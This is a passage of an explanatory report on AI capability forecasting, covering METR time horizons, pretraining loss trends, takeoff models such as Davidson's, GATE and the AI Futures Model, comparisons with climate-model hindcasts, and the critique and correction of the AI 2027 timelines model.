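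The forecast date depends on which doubling time is used. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes six and a half doublings. Counting from o3's release, those doublings would finish at the end of 2028 with a 207-day doubling time, or in mid-2027 with a four-month one.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a constant doubling time of four months, such a shift moves the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months.

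Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to complete tasks on METR's own code, so the horizon depends heavily on whose time is used to measure the tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at 80 per cent success, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. If such a ratio stayed constant, it would delay a milestone by a little over five doublings, or nearly two years at the fast rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, in which case horizons for real work are growing more slowly and the delay has no fixed size.

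Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The straight line on METR's chart may partly reflect which task lengths AI systems were passing through at the time.

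Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) questioned whether the trend is exponential and proposed an S-shaped curve, which would eventually flatten. METR replied that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Results from new models would settle the question if the horizon were still easy to measure, but it no longer is.

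In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires both shorter and longer tasks, and the longest in the 2025 paper took people about 30 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to time. Three successful attempts at a one-month task would take 500 hours, equal to a fifth of all the human time in that paper. Long projects are also harder to mark automatically, because much of their value lies in choices that a program cannot score.

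METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. For tasks this long, the time a person would need is increasingly an estimate, so the vertical axis of METR's chart is now partly a forecast.

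### Scaling laws and the step they leave out

Scaling laws are the closest thing AI forecasting has to a physical law. They concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers score these predictions. They show the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The average over a large body of text is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

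In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in computation, data and model size. The exponent for computation was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore use small models to predict the loss of a much larger one.

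The relation between computing power and loss resembles the one between carbon dioxide and forcing, in which each doubling of the gas adds roughly the same forcing. But physicists can calculate the forcing from how the gas absorbs infrared radiation, while Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent to training runs. Physicists can then divide the forcing by the feedback parameter to get the warming in degrees, with a stated uncertainty. No comparable formula converts loss into the ability to run a research project. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

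Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries tasks and developers reward success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, pretraining loss does not measure the improvement from reinforcement learning.

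### The 2026 change in pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released those losses because he regards progress in prediction as key to understanding advances in AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extended the first line would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take seven years. Under a power law with steadily growing computation, a forecaster would, if anything, have expected the yearly falls to shrink.

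The size of the break is uncertain, since only a few models came after it. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The measurement may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says the scores may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces, and mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. The blogger doubts that, though OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in December, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

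*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the flat stretch was the anomaly. This explanation fits the data well, including the weaker break at Anthropic, whose losses had kept falling in the meantime.

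Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would help to settle the question. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve, OpenAI just increased training computation faster, and if they lie below it, the methods or the data improved. But OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train each model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, which measure ability more broadly by combining many tests, show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that improvements in this can raise test scores while loss barely changes. Until someone tests this hypothesis, forecasters who extrapolate loss will draw different conclusions from the same year than those who extrapolate test scores.

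### Physical laws and fitted trends

Conservation of energy held before industrialisation, when the air contained 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and it would also hold at 1,000. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how the gas absorbs infrared radiation, then calculate the radiative forcing at atmospheric concentrations higher than any in human history. Climate models can therefore provide some information about conditions outside the historical record.

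Unlike conservation laws, parameterisations are not guaranteed to hold under new conditions. A cloud formula tuned to today's clouds may be wrong in a much warmer world. The trends used in AI forecasting are closer to parameterisations than to conservation laws. They summarise what happened under particular training methods and rates of spending, both of which can change within a year.

A cloud formula operates inside a climate model that conserves energy and water, so an error in the formula can change how much sunlight the planet reflects but cannot create heat from nothing. An AI timeline model lacks this kind of constraint. Its forecast often depends mostly on a fitted trend, and if that trend changes, no other equation corrects the forecast.

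Limits on chips and electricity rule out some early dates, but they do not determine what a given amount of computation will achieve. For example, o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had about the same pretraining loss.

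## Theory behind AI takeoff models

Converting a compute requirement into a date is easy if effective compute grows at a constant rate. Takeoff models do not assume a constant rate, because AI that does AI research can change it. Most of these models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth across an economy.

### The condition for acceleration

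Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI developers get out of a given number of arithmetic operations, with today's level set to 1. Let E be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

The constant c makes the equation match the present growth rate. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress when they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The AI Futures Project found that its April 2025 timeline model had in effect set β to zero, so doubling the effort would have permanently doubled the growth rate.

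Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, E grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. In the long run, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. When r is above 1, doubling the AI workforce therefore more than doubles efficiency, which then more than doubles the workforce.

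With β = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 15 years |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times form a shrinking series, 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ..., whose sum never exceeds about 7.7 times the first doubling time. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into less than four years, and A would become infinite. Since no software can be infinitely efficient, the equation must stop being true before then.

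According to the equation, the next doubling would take six weeks after ten doublings and eleven days after twenty. But training an AI system from scratch takes months, as *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) acknowledges. Developers could keep to the equation's schedule only by finding improvements that don't require retraining. Each task must also require some minimum number of operations. The equation includes neither limit, so it can show that progress would accelerate but not how far the acceleration would go.

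An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either. If r is 0.7, β is still 1, and research effort jumps tenfold when AI takes over the research, progress immediately becomes five times as fast. It then slows, but stays above its old rate until efficiency has risen about 200-fold.

### Automating tasks by degrees

AI is unlikely to automate all research at once. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

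The first step is to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though factors as low as 10 or as high as 100 million seem plausible. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size might be enough, which gives a factor of about 100,000. A comparison of brain size with IQ suggests a factor of only about 100.

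The next step is to estimate how long developers would take to cross the gap. In a simple calculation that ignores AI's own contribution, better software, cheaper chips and higher spending together raise effective compute about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

Davidson's full model adds feedback from AI automation to AI development. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. At every time step, the program calculates the size of the largest training run, converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do, and uses the resulting output to update hardware, software and spending.

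Suppose AI can do half the tasks in some field of research. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do its own half on a much larger scale than people did, but this helps less and less because the human half limits total output. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, output rises at most eightfold. More generally, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in the process of automation, since output rises at most twofold when 20 per cent of tasks are automated, but could rise by a factor of 4 to 64 at 75 per cent.

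With Davidson's best-guess settings, crossing the gap would take about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI's help. Across 10,000 simulations with varied settings, the median is 2.9 years, and the middle 80 per cent of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The online description of the model gives a median of 3.6 years.

Davidson then adjusts these results by judgment. He gives more weight to AI crossing the gap in under a year, because a sudden jump in ability could make that happen. But the model ignores the time companies take to deploy AI and reassign staff, which could slow the crossing. His adjusted median is still three years, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 20.

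If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but makes full automation arrive sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has more time to help with the research.

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) follows a similar loop through the world economy. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes that AI can already do 10 per cent of tasks. That share begins to rise when training reaches about 10^30.5 effective operations. Each tenfold increase then adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5, a figure Epoch AI took from Cotra's biological anchors. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, including chips and research, to make people as well off as possible over time. Better software improves every chip already in use, but better chip designs help only as factories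 make new chips.

GATE adds a ceiling on efficiency to the growth equation above. It multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in factors of ten. If the ceiling is 10,000 times today's efficiency, a hundredfold gain covers two of the four factors of ten, which halves the growth rate. This keeps efficiency from becoming infinite, but it requires an estimate of the ceiling.

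GATE's settings also show how much r depends on how effort is measured. Epoch AI took a return of about 1.25 from a 2024 study of software progress by Erdil and colleagues, who measured effort in human labour. GATE measures effort in dollars, and Epoch AI assumed that extra spending increases labour much less than proportionally. It therefore multiplied λ by 0.35, which lowers r to 0.44 and removes the acceleration that a value of 1.25 would give. This adjustment makes sense when companies compete for a small number of skilled people, but much less sense once they can copy an AI researcher onto more chips.

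Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in computing might exceed 10 per cent of world output and that economic growth might reach 2 to 20 times its usual 3 per cent a year. It also describes as unrealistic the result that, with the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 per cent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Climate scientists would call such outputs projections. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI calls them conditional forecasts and says that they do not represent its own view of the future.

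### Improvement without more chips

In Davidson's full model and GATE, computing power can grow. A software intelligence explosion is a narrower idea: AI improves its own algorithms fast enough that progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson argue that this is possible because past returns to research on algorithms look large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

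Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of such an explosion in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their calculation starts once AI can do all the research, and its inputs are the initial speed-up, the value of r and the distance to the limits of software. They allow r to range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that AI makes more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it makes more than ten. The limits on software therefore matter a great deal even in simulations where r is above 1.

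The AI Futures Project objects that Davidson and Houlden measure every improvement as an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. A developer can't turn a thousand mediocre researchers into one very good one, and the AI Futures Project expects better judgment about research to drive most of any intelligence explosion.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests occupy chips for weeks. If the number of chips is fixed, a vast AI workforce might spend most of its time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace an experiment. Economists often describe substitution of this kind with the following formula, where L is research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and both are 1 today:

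research output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The equal weights are only for illustration. The parameter ρ describes how well one input replaces the other. If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, research output only doubles when ρ is −1, but rises fourfold when ρ is −0.5 and 32-fold when ρ is −0.2. Davidson uses −0.5 as a best guess for how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. When ρ is zero, output has no ceiling, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output.

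Any negative ρ eventually stops the loop if K never changes. Once AI researchers are plentiful, adding more contributes almost nothing, so r falls towards zero even if it began well above 1. A 32-fold ceiling would still allow years of progress in a few months.

Several replies try to raise the ceiling or avoid it:

- **Cheaper experiments.** More efficient software reduces the computation that an experiment of a given quality needs, so the same chips can run more of them. In the formula, K grows along with A. But this fails if the informative experiments are the ones at the largest scale, and Davidson's 2026 article on scale-dependent algorithms gives some reason to think they often are.
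- **Better choices.** A researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment. This multiplies the value of K instead of trying to replace it.
- **Different research.** With labour abundant and chips scarce, a company would move towards questions that need more thought and less computation. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project partly for this reason expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the group's model gives.

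Eth and Davidson consider both the cost of experiments and the time needed for retraining, and conclude that possible workarounds could still permit a runaway loop. The evidence supports little more than that possibility. Davidson chose ρ using what he calls "weakly-relevant empirical evidence" from economics, and nobody has yet observed a company increase its research staff a hundredfold without adding chips. A 2026 version of the AI Futures Model simulates retraining the leading system, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

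### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Project divides the process into stages by skill instead of counting tasks across the economy. The first stage is the automation of coding, which the December 2025 version of its model forecasts by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers.

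The second stage ends when an AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The last milestone is superintelligence, defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

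The group's counterpart to r above 1 is a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The scenario assumes that AI has automated all the research and that coding and computing power then stop improving. Whether this happens depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

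With median settings, the loop by itself would slow down, with each doubling taking 20 per cent longer than the last, equivalent to an r of about 0.8. But the settings are uncertain, so doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. In 17 per cent, they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The complete model also includes growing computing power and further gains in coding, so takeoff can be quicker than it would be with taste alone.

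With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. It gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three. Lifland's own forecast put the Automated Coder later, in mid-2032, but gave superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of following within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three. He chose the later date to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He forecast a faster takeoff mostly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and manufacturing chips, and in the wider economy.

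Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, giving a 6 per cent chance that human-level AI does not arrive by 2050. He also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, and he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He thought disagreement about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any parameter. The simulations all share one structure, so their spread understates the uncertainty.

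### Measured quantities and guesses

Some of the numbers in these models come from ordinary records. Others are guesses, and the modellers mostly say so.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a chip factory (*GATE*) | 1.6 to 2.2 years | 635 construction projects, 1990 to 2020 |
| Operations per year from a dollar's worth of AI chips (*GATE*) | 10¹⁸ | Price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip |
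| Doublings of hardware efficiency per doubling of research (Davidson) | About 5 | Fit to past spending and chip performance |
| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research (Davidson) | 1.25 | Past data with "massive uncertainty" and a "shaky estimate" of spending |
| Extra compute from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks (Davidson) | 10,000 times | "guesses weakly informed by evidence from ML and biology" |
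| Highest possible software efficiency (*GATE*) | 50 to 100 million times today's | "highly speculative" |
| Speed-up of hardware research from unlimited AI without new equipment (Davidson) | 100 times | "wild guess" |

The guesses include the values that most affect the models' results. When Davidson varied one parameter at a time, the compute needed for full automation had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap between the compute needed for 20 per cent automation and for full automation. The AI Futures Project based its estimate of how quickly research taste improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This is indirect evidence, and direct tests of taste had barely begun when the project built its model.

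### Comparison with climate feedbacks

Climate feedbacks can also run away in principle. With Forster and colleagues' central values, the Planck response sheds 3.22 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, and the other feedbacks together offset 2.06 of that. Each degree therefore causes another 0.64 of a degree, which causes another 0.41, and so on. The total is 2.8 times the original warming, so 1.2 °C becomes 3.4 °C. If the other feedbacks offset the whole Planck response, the total would have no limit.

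Both calculations use a geometric series. A ratio below 1 makes the temperature settle in the climate calculation, because the terms are amounts of warming. In the AI equation, the terms are the times between doublings, so the same ratio means that each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates without limit.

Climate scientists have good reason to place their ratio below 1, because physical theory and several lines of observation constrain it. The very likely range for climate sensitivity, 2 to 5 °C, corresponds to a ratio of about 0.4 to 0.76.

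No physical law determines r. The data on it come from people improving software, but takeoff models apply it to AI systems improving their successors. The central estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, at about 0.8 for the AI Futures Project's taste-only loop and 1.25 for Davidson's software returns. If the first doubling takes six months, as in the example, a thousandfold gain takes about ten years when r is 0.8 and less than three when r is 1.25.

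## How well the models reproduce the past

When theory doesn't determine a number in a model, modellers can test the value they chose by running the model over a period whose outcome they already know. Climate scientists call this a hindcast, and AI forecasters usually call it a backcast. A bad failure means something is wrong with the model, but a model that passes may still be wrong, since its makers knew the outcome when they built it.

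### The twentieth century with and without people

Climate modellers start a simulation in the mid-nineteenth century and enter the recorded changes in greenhouse gases, sunlight, volcanic eruptions and aerosols (fine particles, many from burning fuel, that on balance cool the planet). They then repeat the run with only the natural changes, in sunlight and volcanic eruptions. The full runs roughly follow the observed warming and cool briefly after large eruptions. The natural runs show almost no long-term warming, and by the late twentieth century they are clearly cooler than the thermometer record. Using such runs and other evidence, the IPCC estimated in 2021 that people had caused about 1.07 °C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, compared with 1.06 °C observed. It estimated the natural contribution at between −0.1 and +0.1 °C.

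Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, explain why matching the observational record is not enough. The record covers a short period of fairly stable climate and only one of the many sequences of weather that could have occurred, and modelers can tune a model to match it more closely. They studied climate models that learn from data instead of solving equations, and they warn that such a model could reproduce the observations without learning the physics, then fail under new conditions. The same warning applies to curves that forecasters fit to AI test scores.

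Ullrich and colleagues want additional tests whose expected results come from theory. For example, each degree of warming should increase the water vapour in the air by about 7 per cent, but global rainfall by only 1 to 2 per cent. They consider conservation laws too weak a test by themselves. Most climate models explicitly conserve only mass and, less exactly, energy, which does not usefully constrain climate sensitivity.

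### Ice ages and warm periods

Past climates are a harder test, because they differ far more from today's than anything in the thermometer record and modellers have rarely tuned their models to match them. At the last glacial maximum, about 20,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The IPCC estimates from evidence such as the chemistry of fossil plankton shells that the Earth was then 5 to 7 °C colder on average than in pre-industrial times. Modellers set the ice sheets, greenhouse gas levels and Earth's orbit to match that period, then see how much the simulated planet cools.

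Some models fail this test. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it on CESM2, an American model with a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. The model had reproduced twentieth-century warming reasonably well, but it simulated more than 11 °C of cooling for the glacial period. They traced the excess cooling to how the model's clouds responded to temperature, and concluded that its projections of future warming were probably too high.

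Researchers also test climate models against warm periods. About three million years ago, carbon dioxide was near its present level and the planet was 2.5 to 4 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Simulations of that period by a group of models averaged 3.2 °C of warming, with individual models ranging from 1.7 to 5.2 °C. The evidence for ancient temperatures is uncertain too, so researchers can more easily use these tests to rule out an extreme model than to choose between two moderate ones.

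### How aerosols hid the differences between models

In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl examined why models with very different climate sensitivities all matched twentieth-century warming. The total human forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and the more sensitive models tended to have smaller forcing. Most of the difference came from aerosols, whose cooling effect varied threefold.

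Two climate models can reproduce the same past warming and still project different future warming. In an invented example, both models have a greenhouse forcing of 2.5 watts per square metre (W/m²). The first warms by 0.8 °C per W/m² and has an aerosol forcing of −1.25 W/m², while the second warms by 0.5 °C per W/m² and has an aerosol forcing of −0.5 W/m². Both produce exactly 1 °C of past warming. If greenhouse forcing later doubles and countries clean up their air enough to end aerosol cooling, the first model gives 4 °C of warming and the second 2.5 °C.

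Modellers responded by measuring each model's forcing directly. They now hold the sea surface temperature fixed in a simulation, change the aerosols, and record how the energy balance shifts. They also rerun the past century with only greenhouse gases or only aerosols. Aerosols cool the industrial north more than the south, and their effect rose and fell at different times in different regions, so the pattern of warming provides information that the global average does not. The link between forcing and sensitivity weakened in the next generation of models. The problem remains in several recent models, which make the middle of the twentieth century too cold, but researchers can now check whether errors in a model's forcing and sensitivity offset each other.

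### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Two months later, a computational physicist writing as titotal examined the model's code and written description in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It is the most thorough examination of this kind that any AI forecasting model has had.

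The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which was then 15 minutes, and extends it to the level a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland put that level at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster, put it at a month and a half. They divided most of the probability about equally between exponential growth and "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

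Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α. Then n doublings take:

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + ... = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/α. With the model's central values, that is 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the beginning of 2029. After t months, it is:

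time horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The formula gives about 2 hours after one year, 38 hours after two years, five working years after three, and nearly 7,000 working years after three and a half. For 2030 it returns a complex number, which can't be a length of time.

Lowering the starting horizon does not change the date when the horizon becomes infinite, because the starting value does not appear in T/α. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

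The curve makes the required horizon matter much less, even if it could be defended as an approximation that the model uses only until it reaches that horizon. Lifland's requirement of ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's of a month and a half, yet the curve reaches it only eight months later, after 37 months instead of 29. Under exponential growth with the same first doubling time, the gap would be more than two years. The date therefore depends mostly on T and α. The forecasters allowed for uncertainty in T but fixed α at 10 per cent in every simulation.

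### Running the model backwards

The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. The code set the present pace at about 1.1 times what it would be without AI and raised this multiplier as AI improved. In titotal's backcast, the overall pace was about 0.6 in 2022, and a value below 1 would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down. The run also implied that progress had sped up by at least 66 per cent since 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated in the same publication that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster. With the multiplier included, the superexponential curve also matched the past time horizons poorly.

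In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the forecasters attributed the poor backcasts largely to a bug in how the code interpolated the multiplier between its present value, 1.1, and the 8.5 Lifland expected when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 (the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, plus 1). The bug made AI's help in the next few years look much too large.

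With the bug fixed, the multiplier can't fall below 1, and the superexponential curve fits the past much better. The exponential curve fits the three earliest results worse. The forecasters admit that the fit is partly luck, because they hadn't run a backcast before publication, and that one would have exposed the bug.

They also compared the corrected multiplier with estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research. They had collected these estimates before looking at the new backcast, and the two agreed fairly well. But the estimates came from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the project, and nobody had measured the actual speed-up. The agreement shows that the model now reflects its makers' beliefs about the past, which it previously did not.

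### Many curves through eleven points

Even a correct backcast would not have shown which shape of curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential curve with a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4 per cent. The other accelerated more gently and never became infinite. The two curves fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

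The critique then presents six curves that someone could defend with a plausible argument, in some cases by ignoring the earliest results. METR had only eleven data points at the time. The table shows when each curve reaches the two levels the forecasters chose for a superhuman coder.

| Assumption | Jurkovic's level (1.5 months) | Lifland's level (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
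| *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–25 continues as an exponential | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| An S-shaped curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The critique endorses none of these curves, and the forecasters liked this part of it. Their reading of a later result shows how little one more data point can settle. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80 per cent time horizon of 26 minutes. The doubling time is about seven months if counted from February, when Anthropic released the model with the 15-minute horizon, and about five if counted from April, when the simulations started. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gives four months, but its calculation leaves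 out a month.

The past data also cannot separate possible causes that grew together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that time horizons and training computation both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. A model in which horizons depend on the date can therefore fit the past as well as one in which they depend on computation, and their forecasts will differ only when the growth of computation changes. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that horizons grow in proportion to computation, so slower growth in computation would slow the growth of horizons. Their derivation assumes that investment in computation also drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an acceleration through software alone.

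This resembles the aerosol problem, in which models that assumed different causes produced the same warming. Climate scientists could tell the causes apart by looking at where and when the warming occurred. METR's chart has a single line, so AI forecasters need to measure other quantities, such as how much AI speeds up its developers' work.

### The graph that the model did not produce

Many readers saw the forecast as a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which plotted past AI systems along a steeply rising curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last, but the model used 10 per cent. titotal found that the model had not produced the curve, and Lifland confirmed that it was meant to give only a rough idea. The graph also left out METR's two earliest results, for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors,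 and Kokotajlo had cited versions of this graph with new AI results as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call".

The forecasters apologised and agreed that they should have plotted one of the model's own simulations or labelled the curve clearly. They later found that another bug had made the curve differ from its caption. But they argue that the mistake weakened their case, because the published curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical simulation. The new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates beside the right curve. They also accept that those results were better evidence of the speed of doubling than of whether it was accelerating.

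### What the forecasters conceded and defended

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and it paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting all the mistakes they found, along with a few smaller problems, moved the simpler method's median date with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Fixing the bug in the multiplier accounted for nine months of the delay.

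The forecasters also largely gave up part of their second method. That method was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulations used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment. They maintain that they disclosed this, though not clearly enough. They agreed that the step served little purpose, and the model they released in December 2025 omits it.

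That model gives a date about five years later than the old superexponential curve. The AI Futures Project attributes two of those years to a smaller effect from AI assistance before coding is fully automated, and about one year each to the limited supply of computing power for experiments, slower growth in computing power and staff, and new parameter estimates.

On superexponential growth itself, the forecasters did not retreat. They now think they should have given it more than their original 45 per cent, for two reasons:

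- **Infinite horizons.** Because METR measures tasks in human time, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.
- **Skills that carry over.** Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and correction of mistakes, and these skills help with every long task. Later doublings should therefore be easier.

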